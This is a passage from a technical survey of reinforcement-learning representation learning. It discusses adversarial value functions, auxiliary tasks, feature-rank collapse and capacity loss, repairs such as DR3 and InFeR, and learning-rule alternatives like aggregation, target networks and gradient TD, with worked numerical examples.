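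The third row also uses two policies, but both take the 2 at Z. Their values contain no information about how Y depends on the action at Z, so the features keep Y's estimate at half of Z's. Adding policies helps only if they differ in ways that matter later. Even the successful pair is sensitive to errors because its weights are large: if each of Y's features were off by 0.1, Y's estimate could be off by 0.7.

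### Preparing for every policy

To avoid guessing which policies will matter, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, judge features by the policy whose values they fit worst:

L(φ) = max over π of min over θ of Σ [φ(s)·θ − V^π(s)]²

The sum counts every state equally, including states the agent never visits. The shared features in Young and Sutton's worst-case example have an error of 9 by this measure, even though they fit every state on the current path exactly.

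There are infinitely many policies, because a policy can mix actions in any proportion. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the largest error always occurs at one of a finite number of value functions, all of which belong to deterministic policies. They call these adversarial value functions.

To find an adversarial value function, one assigns each state a positive or negative weight and finds the policy that maximises the weighted sum of the state values. Each state's weight also carries forward, with discounting, to the states that follow it, so a state's total is its own weight plus what it receives from earlier states. The policy maximises the return where this total is positive and minimises it where the total is negative.

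For example, suppose the weights are 1 for X, 1 for Y and −3 for Z. Y's weight carries over to Z, giving Z a total of −2, so the policy takes the worst action at Z, which is worth 2. X has a positive total, so the policy takes the best action there, which is worth 4. The resulting adversarial value function is (4, 1, 2). The example has six deterministic policies but only four adversarial value functions, because the middle action at Z is neither the best nor the worst.

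An environment with n states has at most 2ⁿ adversarial value functions. With ten states and four actions, the maximum is 1,024, compared with about a million deterministic policies. This maximum still grows exponentially with n, and finding the adversarial value function for a given set of weights is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The practical version therefore samples some value functions and minimises the average error instead of the largest one. The best features are then the principal components of the sample, the directions in which its value functions have the largest average squares. In the example, no two features can express all four adversarial value functions exactly, but the best two leave a total squared error of 0.39 across all four and rank X and Y correctly for each one. The error is small because Y and Z always change together. It would be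 larger in a problem with many independent choices.

Bellemare and colleagues also give a guarantee for least-squares policy iteration, a version of approximate policy iteration with linear features. The squared loss of the final policies is at most a constant times the features' worst-case error. The guarantee assumes the algorithm samples all states equally, so it does not cover agents that learn mostly from states on their current path.

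They tested the idea in a four-room grid world like the one Ghosh and Bellemare used. Features trained on the value function of a uniformly random policy represented little more than the distance to the goal, and the agent failed to learn a good policy with them, even with more features. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen deterministic policies gave even worse features, because almost all of those policies avoid the goal. Features trained on 1,000 adversarial value functions captured individual rooms and paths between distant squares, and led to much better policies than features trained on the single value function.

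Both the choice of policies and their number therefore mattered. However, Bellemare and colleagues computed the adversarial value functions using a table and a known model of the environment. An agent with both could solve the problem directly, and they say the algorithm has limited practical relevance in this form.

### The value-improvement path

An agent will never adopt most of the policies this worst-case measure covers. *The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposes fitting only the value functions the agent encounters as it improves. A value-improvement path is a sequence of value functions in which no state-action pair's value decreases and the last function is optimal.

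Their theorem covers approximate policy iteration. If the features can approximate every value function along the algorithm's path to within ε, the loss of the eventual policies is at most

2γε / (1 − γ)²

Both errors are averages over states and actions, but with different weightings. At γ = 0.99, ε is multiplied by 19,800, so an error of 0.001 along the path still allows an eventual loss of about 20. The theorem supports representing the whole path but gives little assurance about any particular agent.

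The agent has no access to its future value functions, so Dabney and colleagues used its past ones as auxiliary tasks. They compared two such tasks with two based on random rewards, adding each to Double DQN.

| Auxiliary task | Policy that the agent evaluates | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Past policies | Greedy policies of older copies of the network | Real |
| Past mixtures | Current greedy policy, tracked at several different speeds | Real |
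| Cumulant policies | Best policies for random rewards | Real |
| Cumulant values | Best policies for random rewards | Random |

The past-policies task works like the second row of the X, Y and Z example, where the values of two earlier policies were enough to express those of a better one. It would fail if the next improvement depended on a choice that all the past policies had made the same way.

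Dabney and colleagues trained each agent on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three runs per game, and saved the network every 2 million frames. After training, they measured how well a linear function of each saved network's features could fit the agent's value estimates from up to 30 million frames earlier or later. The agents' ranking by how well their features fitted future estimates largely matched the theory's prediction. The past-policies and past-mixtures agents also scored highest in the games, and the abstract reports mean and median scores about twice those of Double DQN.

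Adding past mixtures to Rainbow raised the mean score but not the median. Rainbow already predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average, which may shape its features in a similar way to past mixtures.

Features that fitted future estimates better also tended to precede higher scores. Over training, the correlation between fitting error and later performance was −0.995 with past policies and −0.895 with past mixtures, but only −0.518 for plain Double DQN. These correlations don't establish that better features caused the higher scores, as Dabney and colleagues acknowledge, because features and scores both tend to improve during training. The test also measured how well the features fitted the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong, so features that fitted mistaken estimates perfectly would still do well.

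### Random rewards

Cumulant values had the lowest overall scores of the four tasks, but they did best in some games where exploration is especially hard. Lyle and Rowland (2021) offer an explanation in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*. An agent that has not found any rewards can predict its returns perfectly by estimating every value as zero, so its features may collapse, as they can in self-prediction. Random rewards prevent this by giving the network nonzero values to predict.

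They analysed what happens when TD learning trains the features through a very large number of outputs, each with fixed random weights. The table shows what the features converge to.

| What the outputs predict | If the real reward is always zero | If there are real rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The same value function many times | Zero | Multiples of that value function |
| The values of several policies | Zero | Multiples of the average policy's value function |
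| Values with several discount factors | Zero | Multiples of the value function for the average discount factor |
| The values of random rewards | Random mixtures of many value functions | The same |

The second row seems to contradict the case for training on several policies. Each output's error reaches the features through that output's own random weights. With enough outputs for every policy, these updates average out, as if the agent were learning about one mixed policy. In the X, Y and Z example, mixing the policies that take the 2 and the 3 at Z gives values of 4 for X, 1.5 for Y and 2.5 for Z. Features that are all multiples of these values would rank X above Y again.

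Lyle and Rowland show that the agent can avoid this averaging if the output weights for different policies start perpendicular to each other, so that each policy trains a separate part of the features. The problem may also be less severe in ordinary networks, where the output weights change during training. When they let these weights change in a small grid world, the features no longer developed as the theory predicted.

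They then added random rewards to Double DQN on five Atari games and on a version of Pong that hides negative rewards. The agent generally did well where rewards were sparse, particularly in Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved in games with frequent rewards, which they had not expected, though learning was unstable in Seaquest.

### How the learning rule shapes the features

Two agents can predict the same value functions and still learn different features. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compared training on complete returns with TD learning. It used one artificial reward per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The value functions for these rewards make up the successor representation.

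Training on complete returns makes the features converge to the leading singular vectors of the successor representation. TD learning can settle only on features that are closed under the environment's transitions, a property that Ghosh and Bellemare linked to stability. Bootstrapping on artificial rewards can thus produce stable features as a by-product, but the result assumes that all states are equally common and that training can adjust each state's features separately.

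TD learning may also never converge. Suppose three states follow one another in a cycle and the network has two features. The updates favour a feature that is the same in every state, but no closed pair of features contains it, so the features keep rotating. Le Lan and colleagues proved that every pair in the rotation is equally good, on average, for learning the values of a random reward.

A large problem has too many states to give each its own reward, so agents use a smaller number of random rewards. For complete returns, Le Lan and colleagues bound the difference between the resulting features and the ideal ones. Bringing this bound below 0.1 takes at least 100 more rewards than features. Rewards that reflect the environment's transitions can be more efficient. In tests on the four-room grid world and a sparse-reward version of Mountain Car, the two best pre-training methods used such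 rewards instead of purely random ones.

### Proto-value networks

*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves et al., 2023) applied artificial rewards to Atari on a larger scale. Each reward comes from a small network with fixed random weights, which outputs 1 for a chosen fraction of game images and 0 for the rest, and tends to give similar images the same output. The main network learns a value function for each reward under a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.

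The target for each reward therefore uses the average of the next action values instead of the maximum. For example, if the reward for an image is 1, the next values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. Q-learning would use the maximum, 6, which gives a target of 6.94. The random policy never changes, so greedification cannot alter the values that the features are trained to fit. Replacing the average with the maximum greatly lowered the median score, which suggests that this matters in practice.

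Farebrother and colleagues trained the features on recorded play from 46 games, without using the real rewards. They then froze the encoder and trained only an agent's final linear layer on 3.75 million steps of new play. This agent outperformed agents with frozen features from SPR, from imitation of the recorded actions, or from an earlier random-reward method. In many games, it was competitive with a DQN agent trained for 50 million steps. That comparison doesn't count the recorded data used for pre-training, so it shows only that the agent needed less experience with rewards.

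More tasks did not always help. In tests on five games, a network of twice the standard width did best with 10 artificial rewards, while one of eight times the width did best with 50 to 100. This may be because the tasks share the network's capacity, but Farebrother and colleagues were surprised that a network with tens of millions of parameters could support so few tasks, and could not explain why adding more made the features worse. The type of reward also mattered, and rewards that assigned 0 or 1 to each image regardless of its appearance worked poorly.

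Later work still uses artificial and borrowed rewards. Echchahed and Castro list proto-value networks among current auxiliary tasks, along with predicting random features of observations and predicting values over several time horizons. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes auxiliary rewards from the other tasks in a benchmark. It keeps only those that give distinct outputs on the collected data, since a duplicate adds no new value function. For example, in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, climbing stairs and moving on a slide have the same reward function and differ only in the environment's layout.

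### Values that the agent can express but does not learn

The features that solved the X, Y and Z example can express the best policy's values, but the agent must still learn the right weights. Suppose its current weights are (0, 1), which give the values of the policy that takes the 3 at Z. The agent then estimates X at 4 and Y at 2, so it always chooses X. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the correct value for X, so further visits to X produce no error and leave the weights unchanged. Learning that Z is worth 6 would correct the estimate for Y, but the agent can reach Z only through Y. It therefore needs exploration or stored transitions, as in the five-state problems.

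Training on many value functions does not remove interference either. The feature vectors for X and Y are (4, 4) and (1, 2). Their overlap is 12, and X's overlap with itself is 32, so a TD update that raises X's estimate by 1 raises Y's by 0.375. A different pair of features, such as one that gives (1, 0) for X, (0, 1) for Y and (¼, 1) for Z, could express exactly the same value functions with no overlap between X and Y. The ability to express many value functions therefore does not determine which pair the network learns.

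The Atari experiments measured scores and, in one case, how well the features fitted future estimates. They did not test whether the agents switched less often between policies or escaped bad ones more often.

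## Features that deteriorate during training

A network can have adequate features early in training and lose them later, partly because of value learning itself. Its features may vary in fewer directions, consecutive states may develop increasingly similar features, and the network may become slower to fit new targets. In other experiments, by contrast, value learning left a network generalising less than it did before training.

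### Measuring feature rank

The features of a set of states form a matrix with one row per state and one column per feature. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the features vary. A trained network's features nearly always vary a little in every direction, so researchers count only the directions that matter. They identify these directions using singular values, which measure how large the features are along each direction.

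*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) counts how many of the feature matrix's largest singular values are needed to reach 99 per cent of the sum of all its singular values. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) divides the matrix by the square root of the number of states and counts the singular values above a fixed threshold, such as 0.01. The table applies both measures to two states with two features.

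| Features of the two states | Scaled singular values | Needed for 99% of the sum | Above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0.005) and (1, −0.005) | 1 and 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.001, 0.001) and (0.001, −0.001) | 0.001 and 0.001 | 2 | 0 |

The features in the second row can still express any two values. If the states are C and D from Young and Sutton's worst-case example, worth 2 and −1, the weights must be (0.5, 300), compared with (0.5, 1.5) for the first row. Gradient descent corrects the difference between the two estimates 40,000 times more slowly than in the first row, because its speed depends on the square of the singular value. In practice, C and D are aliased. In the third row, the features have shrunk towards zero, which only the fixed threshold detects.

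### Rank falls under repeated bootstrapping

Kumar and colleagues tracked the rank of the last hidden layer in DQN on Atari, SAC on simulated robots, and a Q-network in small grid worlds. When the agents learned from recorded data, the rank rose or held steady at first, then dropped in all three settings. On Atari, it often ended between 20 and 100, although the layer had 512 features. Four times as much data, with much broader coverage, did not prevent the drop. When agents collected their own data, more updates per step made the rank drop sooner. Performance generally fell along with the rank.

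Several controlled tests narrowed down the cause.

| Change to training | Did the rank still collapse? |
|---|---|
| Evaluate one fixed policy | Yes |
| Start each round of fitting with a new network | Yes |
| Train on complete returns | No |
| Train on the optimal values (grid world) | No |

Changing policies and a badly degraded network therefore can't fully explain the deterioration, and bootstrapping seems essential to it. In the grid world, Kumar and colleagues also measured how well a linear function of the features could fit the optimal values. The error grew as the features' rank fell, and by the end the features could not predict those values at all.

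Their theory offers two explanations. In the simpler one, each round of fitting and backing up multiplies a component of the value function by some factor s. After k rounds, a reward along that component contributes 1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ⁻¹. For components with s = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the contributions are equal after one round, are 1.9 and 1.5 after two, and approach 10 and 2, so the weaker component ends up a fifth as large as the stronger one.

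Exact backups, which lose nothing, produce the same imbalance because long-term values tend to vary less from state to state than rewards do, so the imbalance does not prove damage. The other explanation, which concerns the features directly, is that gradient descent in a multi-layer linear network enlarges big singular values much faster than small ones, and the resulting network then supplies the targets for the next round. The tests with complete returns are better evidence than either model that bootstrapping causes more loss than the task requires.

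### Consecutive states become more alike

In the follow-up paper *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that only some forms of bootstrapping are harmful. They trained four learners on 1 per cent of a DQN agent's recorded play in two Atari games, and measured the feature overlap φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) between each state-action pair and the next.

| Learner | Next action used in the target | Overlap |
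|---|---|---|
| Regression on complete returns | None | Low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | The recorded action | Low and stable |
| TD learning | A new draw from the policy that produced the data | Kept rising |
| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimate | Kept rising |

Offline SARSA and TD learning evaluate the same policy and have the same target on average, but TD learning may draw an action that the data do not contain at that state. The network then uses its estimate for that action as a target, even though it never trains on that action in that state.

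Kumar and colleagues explain the result through the noise in gradient descent. Many settings of a large network fit the data equally well, and noise makes some of them more stable than others. Under a simplifying assumption about the noise, and looking only at the final layer, training favours settings that make this sum small:

Σ [φ(s, a)·φ(s, a) − γ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′)]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and both pairs have the features (1, 0), so this transition contributes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the sum. If the next pair's features grow to (10, 0), the contribution falls to 1 − 9 = −8. No other term offsets this fall unless the next pair also appears in the data as a current pair. In that case, its own squared length of 100 is added, so the growth no longer lowers the sum.

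They also proved that linear TD learning cannot converge if

Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) ≥ (1/γ) Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s, a)

The two-state problem from the discussion of divergence meets this condition. With features of 1 and 2, the left side is 2 + 4 = 6 and the right side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6. If the feature is 1 in both states, the sides are 2 and about 2.2, and TD converges. Similarity alone therefore does not cause divergence here. The condition can hold only when the next features are longer, on average, than the current ones.

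Another test started DQN and CQL (an offline method that penalises overestimated values) from a network that already performed well. With further training, the overlaps rose and the policies got worse immediately. The training losses stayed generally small, so, as in the worst-case example, a small loss did not mean a good policy.

### Losing the ability to fit new targets

An improving agent must keep changing its predictions. Lyle and colleagues define a network's capacity as how closely it can fit a new target function within a fixed number of updates, starting from its current weights. A network with plenty of parameters can still lose capacity, for example because many of its ReLU units have become stuck at zero.

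One experiment tested for capacity loss, a decline in a network's ability to fit new functions, without using reinforcement learning. A network learned to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The researchers then replaced the targets with those of a new random network, and repeated this 30 times. Smaller networks fitted each new function less well than the last. Networks with about a million parameters fitted later functions better, so capacity loss depends on how hard the task is for the network.

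In the Atari test, networks from DQN, QR-DQN (which predicts the distribution of returns instead of just the average) and Rainbow agents were saved throughout training, then retrained on random targets. Networks saved later in training fit these targets modestly worse in most games. Random targets make the test fair across agents, but a real agent's next targets usually resemble its current ones, so the test may exaggerate how hard it is for the agent to fit them.

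Feature rank fell more severely, but mainly in games with rare rewards. It fell most for QR-DQN, whose many outputs all learn to predict zero in these games, pushing the shared features towards zero too. In Pong, where rewards are frequent, the rank did not show the same steady fall.

In games where Rainbow scored below human level, agents with low rank generally reached less than half the human score. One run on a version of Pong without negative rewards made no progress until its rank recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that sufficient rank appears to be necessary for learning but does not guarantee it. The evidence that it is necessary consists of a correlation and a single run. The direction of causation is still uncertain, because an agent that finds no rewards also gets little training signal to develop varied features.

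### Networks that share too little

The deterioration described so far involves too much sharing between states. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues found in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that TD learning can also reduce sharing, making a network behave more like a table, in which updating one state's value leaves the others unchanged.

Their argument starts with a table, whose values we can split into components. Some components vary smoothly along the agent's path, and others change sharply from one step to the next. If λ measures how much of a component remains, on average, after one step, TD learning shrinks the error in that component in proportion to

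exp(−t(1 − γλ))

where t is training time. A component that is the same in every state has λ = 1, and one that flips sign at every step has λ = −1. At γ = 0.99, their errors shrink at rates of 0.01 and 1.99. By t = 1, about 86 per cent of the error in the alternating component is gone, but only 1 per cent of the error in the constant one. Training on complete returns reduces both at the same rate.

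TD learning fits sharp local differences in value early and learns the overall level of the values late, because information about distant rewards takes many updates to reach earlier states. A neural network trained on these early targets has to develop features that separate neighbouring states. To test whether this has lasting effects, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly varying targets, then on a real value function. The networks fitted the states they trained on but gave poor estimates for states in between.

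The argument is less secure for deep networks than for the tabular case. Lyle and colleagues derive two side effects of finite gradient steps. One discourages large gradients, which limits interference, but the other encourages consecutive states to change together. They argue, but do not prove, that sharp early targets favour separation.

To measure sharing in deep agents, they made one update for each of many stored transitions and recorded how it changed the value of every sampled state. They call the approximate rank of the resulting matrix the update rank. A table has the highest possible update rank, since each update changes the value of only one state. If every update changes the values of all states in the same proportions, the rank is 1.

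DQN agents in Atari games with frequent rewards developed a higher update rank than untrained networks, and their updates became more like those of a tabular learner. Where agents found no reward, the update rank stayed low. Lyle and colleagues then compared two policy-gradient agents on Procgen, with ten training levels per game and four runs each. PPO shares one encoder between actor and critic, while DAAC gives each its own. DAAC's critic, which learned only from value errors, had the highest update rank early in training in every game.

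In a small simulation, both very little and very broad sharing between neighbouring states caused problems. An agent moved around a ring of 50 states but updated only 40 of them. With very little sharing, it fitted those 40 states but predicted zero for the other ten. With a lot of sharing and γ = 0.99, TD learning diverged, but training on complete returns did not. With complete returns, broad sharing gave better estimates for the other ten states but blurred the sharp change in value at the reward.

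Harmful generalisation can mean generalising too much or too little. The evidence for too much comes from long training on fixed data or from training with rare rewards, while the evidence for too little comes from training with frequent rewards. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* describes generalising too little, or memorisation, as a subtler form of capacity loss.

### Copying the finished agent into a new network

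If sharp early targets cause the memorisation, a new network trained only on the final agent's outputs should avoid it. Training a network this way is called distillation. Lyle and colleagues trained DQN agents on four Atari games for 50 million frames, then trained new networks either to match the agents' values or to imitate their actions.

Both kinds of copy changed their chosen action less often than the original when the input was noisy or blended two observations. The networks that imitated actions were the most robust, and in three of the four games they matched or nearly matched the original's score.

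They also distilled the PPO policies on Procgen and tested them on new levels. The copies generalised to those levels at least as well as the originals, with significant improvements in five games, including Bigfish and Bossfight. PPO's critic uses TD learning, so a new policy network avoids the effects of both the critic's gradients and changing targets, and the experiment does not separate the two.

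Distillation makes a policy more consistent but does not improve its choices. If an agent goes left in the worst-case example, its distilled copy would also go left.

### Penalties on rank and overlap

Several repairs act during training instead. They target different symptoms, and a repair for one can leave another untouched.

| Repair | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Rank penalty | The gap between the largest and smallest singular values |
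| DR3 | The overlap between consecutive state-action pairs |
| InFeR | The network's ability to reproduce functions from the start of training |
| Unit-length or layer normalisation | The size of the features |
| Resets | The weights of some or all layers |

The rank penalty that Kumar and colleagues proposed in a 2020 paper adds the square of the largest singular value to the loss and subtracts the square of the smallest. They tested it on 16 Atari games with 5 per cent of the recorded data. It improved DQN in all 16, with a median gain of 74.5 per cent, and CQL in 11, with a median gain of 14.1 per cent. When agents collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median score by 20.6 per cent but lowered DQN's by 11.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom and not the cause.

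DR3 adds the overlap φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) to the loss. The next table shows normalised scores over 17 Atari games, averaged over an entire long training run so that deterioration lowers the score. REM is an offline method that combines several Q-functions.

| Recorded data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
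| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The gains were larger in some maze tasks with a simulated ant. After 3 million updates, CQL alone scored 0.3 and 0.0 on the two largest mazes, while CQL with DR3 scored 26.3 and 28.3. On the simplest maze the scores were close, at 87 and 90. Each score is an average of three runs.

DR3 also stopped the rank from collapsing, though nothing in the penalty requires that. A network could lower the penalty by rescaling alone. For example, halving every feature and doubling the final weights cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves every estimate unchanged. Agents trained with DR3 still fell back somewhat from their best scores. Kumar and colleagues tested DR3 only on recorded data, so they did not measure its effect on agents that collect their own data as they learn.

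### Holding on to the initial features

Lyle and colleagues' method, InFeR, adds ten linear outputs to the last hidden layer and trains each one to match 100 times its own value at the start of training. If an output was 0.02 for some state, its target for that state is always 2. Features that collapsed to zero would give an output of 0 and a squared error of 4, so the loss penalises collapse even when the agent finds no reward.

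On the digit task, InFeR prevented most of the capacity loss. Across 57 Atari games, it improved Rainbow overall, mostly in games where Rainbow was well below human level. The gain was large in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. Double DQN scored nothing in that game on its own, but with InFeR it overtook plain Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, even though it still explored only through occasional random actions. InFeR slowed learning in other games, such as Asteroids and James Bond.

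Lyle and colleagues tested two explanations of how InFeR works. The first was that it preserves some useful random features. Giving Rainbow's final layer the features of an untrained network should then have worked as well, but it brought no improvement. The second was that InFeR constrains the whole network, in which case a wider layer should leave more room for learning values. In games where InFeR had hurt performance, doubling the width reduced, removed or even reversed the disadvantage. InFeR therefore seems to work by slowing change throughout the network, which also makes the network somewhat less flexible.

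### Normalisation and resets

Scaling every feature vector to length 1 also limits the value estimates. If the final layer's weights are (3, 4), no estimate can exceed 5. Without the scaling, an action the agent has never tried might have features of (6, 8) and an estimate of 50. Q-learning would then choose that action and use 50 in its target.

Unit-length features also rule out the condition under which Kumar and colleagues proved that TD cannot converge, since the next features can no longer be longer than the current ones. TD can still diverge, because features can grow along one direction while shrinking along another. Scaling also makes (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) identical, so the network loses any distinction that depended on length.

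Hussing and colleagues reported in 2024 that inflated value estimates explain much of the failure to learn when an agent makes many updates per step. Scaling features to unit length let their agents keep learning without resets, which supports the view that normalisation helps by limiting overestimation.

Normalisation may also help by making optimisation easier. In 2021, Gogianu and colleagues studied spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can magnify its input, and recovered most of its benefit by adjusting the size of the parameter updates instead. Layer normalisation could help in both ways, since it controls the size of the features and the gradients.

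Two 2025 studies, by Luo and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, reported gains from layer normalisation. In 2026, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found more varied features in MR.Q, which has a normalised encoder. These results do not show which explanation is right, or whether updates at one state did less damage elsewhere.

Nikishin and colleagues proposed in 2022 that agents periodically reset some layers to new random weights and keep the replay buffer, so that the new weights can learn from all the stored experience. This can restore units that have stopped responding. But a reset does not change the learning rule, so it may not prevent another decline. In Kumar and colleagues' grid-world test, the rank collapsed even though every round of fitting started with a new network.

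### Does higher rank mean a better agent?

The link between rank and return is less reliable than the early results suggest. Lyle and colleagues found that predicting random rewards raised the rank and improved the score in Montezuma's Revenge, but could slow learning in complex games with frequent rewards. The rank penalty made DQN worse when it collected its own data. Adding DR3, which does not target rank, to CQL gave a median gain of 31.5 per cent, more than twice that of the rank penalty. Kumar and colleagues caution that a higher rank may not mean a better solution.

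Gulcehre and colleagues examined the question more broadly in 2022, using several offline benchmarks and many training settings. They found a direct association between rank and performance only in restricted conditions, and it disappeared when they varied the settings more widely. A very low rank can still be a problem, since features that are zero everywhere can't support a policy. Above that level, how many directions are useful depends on the task. Le Lan and colleagues found lower effective dimensions in higher-scoring agents, although that measure ignores the scale of the features.

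All these measures can miss harmful overlaps between states on different paths, as the worst-case example shows. B and E have the features (1, 0), and C and D have (0, 1). The four states use both directions equally, so the rank is as high as two features allow and the rank penalty is zero. B leads to D and C leads to E, and the overlap within each pair is 0, so DR3 has nothing to correct. Every vector has length 1. An agent with these features would pass all three checks and still always end up going left.

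## Changing the learning rule instead of the features

An agent with Young and Sutton's harmful features might still find the right path if it weighted its errors differently, computed its targets differently or waited longer before changing its policy. Such changes to the learning rule are the main alternative to representation learning as a remedy.

### Fixed weights instead of on-policy weights

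In the oscillating example, B, C, D and E are worth 0, 2, 1 and 3 whichever way the agent goes, because its only choice is at A. The estimates change only because the agent weights each state's error by how often it visits that state. If all four states have equal weight throughout training, the estimate is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 for B and E, and (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for C and D. These estimates don't change, so the oscillation ends. But left and right look equally good, so the policy depends on how the agent breaks ties.

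Other fixed weights favour one side. The table gives the estimates for B and C and the resulting choice.

| Weights | Oscillating | Two fixed points | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Switches forever | Depends on the start | Left |
| All equal | 1.5 and 1.5: tie | −0.5 and 0.5: right | 1.5 and 0.5: left |
| B and C count three times as much as D and E | 0.75 and 1.75: right | −0.25 and 1.25: right | 0.75 and 1.25: right |
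| D and E count three times as much as B and C | 2.25 and 1.25: left | −0.75 and −0.25: right | 2.25 and −0.25: left |

The third row solves all three problems without changing the features, by giving most weight to the two states that the agent compares at A. No policy produces these weights, because every visit to B leads to D and every visit to C leads to E. The agent would have to reweight its updates and know which states to favour.

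A more practical way to get fixed weights is to use data from a single fixed policy. Young and Sutton mention this option but warn that the fixed policy can limit the agent's performance. In the oscillating example, the agent learns to go right only if the fixed policy goes right less than half the time. In the worst-case example, the agent learns to go left regardless of the fixed policy.

### When aggregation stops oscillation

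*Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2011) names two causes of oscillation in TD methods. The weights in the fit may depend on the policy, and the fit may not be monotone, meaning that raising a target can lower some estimate. Averaging within groups of states, with fixed weights, removes both causes. *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2010) states that policy iteration always settles on one policy when it evaluates policies this way.

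It can settle on the wrong one. With equal weights and bootstrapped targets, the estimates x (for B and E) and y (for C and D) in the oscillating example satisfy

x = ½(−1 + y) + ½(3)

y = ½(−1 + x) + ½(1)

The solution is x = 4/3 and y = 2/3, so the agent permanently goes left. Bertsekas warns that convergence does not guarantee good performance, although it improves the error bound. With γ = 0.99 and equally accurate evaluations, the bound on the eventual loss is 100 times smaller when the policies converge than when they cycle.

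Fixed weights alone may not stop oscillation when the true values depend on the policy. A simplified version of a two-state problem from the 2010 paper shows why. In state 1, the agent can stay and earn a reward of 1, or move to state 2 and earn nothing. State 2 leads back to state 1 with no reward. The single feature has the value 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

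If the agent always stays, the true values are 10 and 9. The best equal-weight fit has w = 5.6, which gives estimates of 5.6 and 11.2. Moving then looks better than staying (10.1 versus 6.0). If the agent always moves, both values are 0 and staying looks better. The policy therefore keeps switching, even though the weights on the states are fixed.

With bootstrapped targets, the equal-weight fit for the policy that stays is w = 0.43. Staying looks better under this fit too, so the policy is stable, as Bertsekas's conditions imply. But the value estimates are very inaccurate, with state 1 estimated at 0.43 when its true value is 10.

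The guarantee also requires the grouped problem to stay the same. *Biased Aggregation, Rollout, and Enhanced Policy Improvement for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a scheme that rebuilds the grouped problem around each new policy's value function. Under this scheme, the policies' values oscillate within a range that depends on the grouping, even when each policy is evaluated exactly.

### Target networks and gradient TD

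DQN computes its targets with a target network, an older copy of its value network. The targets stay fixed until this copy is refreshed, so between refreshes the agent is solving an ordinary regression problem.

As the comparison with fitted Q-iteration showed, this removes divergence with some features but only slows it with others. With the features 1 and 2, which made TD diverge in the earlier example, w grows about 400 million times over 1,000 ordinary updates. If the agent instead refreshes a target network every 1,000 updates, w grows by only 8 per cent over the same period. It still grows without limit, but a training run might end before anyone noticed.

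Target networks do not remove the bad fixed point in the worst-case example. Approximate value iteration completes every fit before refreshing its targets, and it has the same fixed point.

Gradient TD deals with divergence more directly. An ordinary TD update does not account for how changing the weights also changes the target, so it does not follow the gradient of any fixed error. Gradient TD minimises the projected Bellman error, which is the squared distance between the current estimates and the closest fit to their Bellman backup that the features can express. With the features 1 and 2, that fit has a weight of 1.08w, so the error is zero only when w is 0. Following the gradient shrinks w slowly, taking about 4,300 average updates to reduce it a thousandfold with a step size of 0.1. The method also needs a second set of weights, because the gradient is a product of averages that a single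 transition cannot estimate.

In the worst-case example, an agent that always goes left estimates B at 0 and C at −1. These estimates have zero projected Bellman error on the left path, so gradient TD does not change them. In 2010, Maei and colleagues extended gradient TD to learn a greedy policy from data collected by a fixed policy. The state frequencies then no longer depend on the greedy policy, but the features still bias the estimates towards left. If the fixed policy goes each way half the time, the bootstrapped solution is 2 for B and 0 for C.

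### Delusion-free Q-learning

Lu and colleagues remedy delusional bias by storing each value with the conditions that its action choices place on the weights. In their four-state example, the value of a₂ at s₃ is stored with the condition that θ₁ is negative. Choosing a₂ at s₂ requires the opposite, so the algorithm does not use that value as a target when updating a₂ at s₂. By ruling out such combinations, it finds the best policy that the features allow.

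This removes errors caused by combining incompatible choices. The worst-case example contains no such combinations, so rejecting them would change nothing for an agent whose states still share weights. The exact version of the algorithm would still avoid the harmful sharing, because it stores values separately for each state and action, as a table does.

### Smaller policy changes

Another approach limits how far the policy moves at each step. *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two ways to do this. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, mixes the new greedy policy with the current one. Other methods penalise the difference between successive policies.

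The aim is to keep the agent near states where its value estimates are accurate. Sandhu and Parr (2026) calculate in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* that, to guarantee improvement at γ = 0.99, an agent must change its action probabilities by less than a quarter of 1 per cent in any state. PPO and a related method, TRPO, typically make changes at least 20 times too large for the guarantee, yet they often work well.

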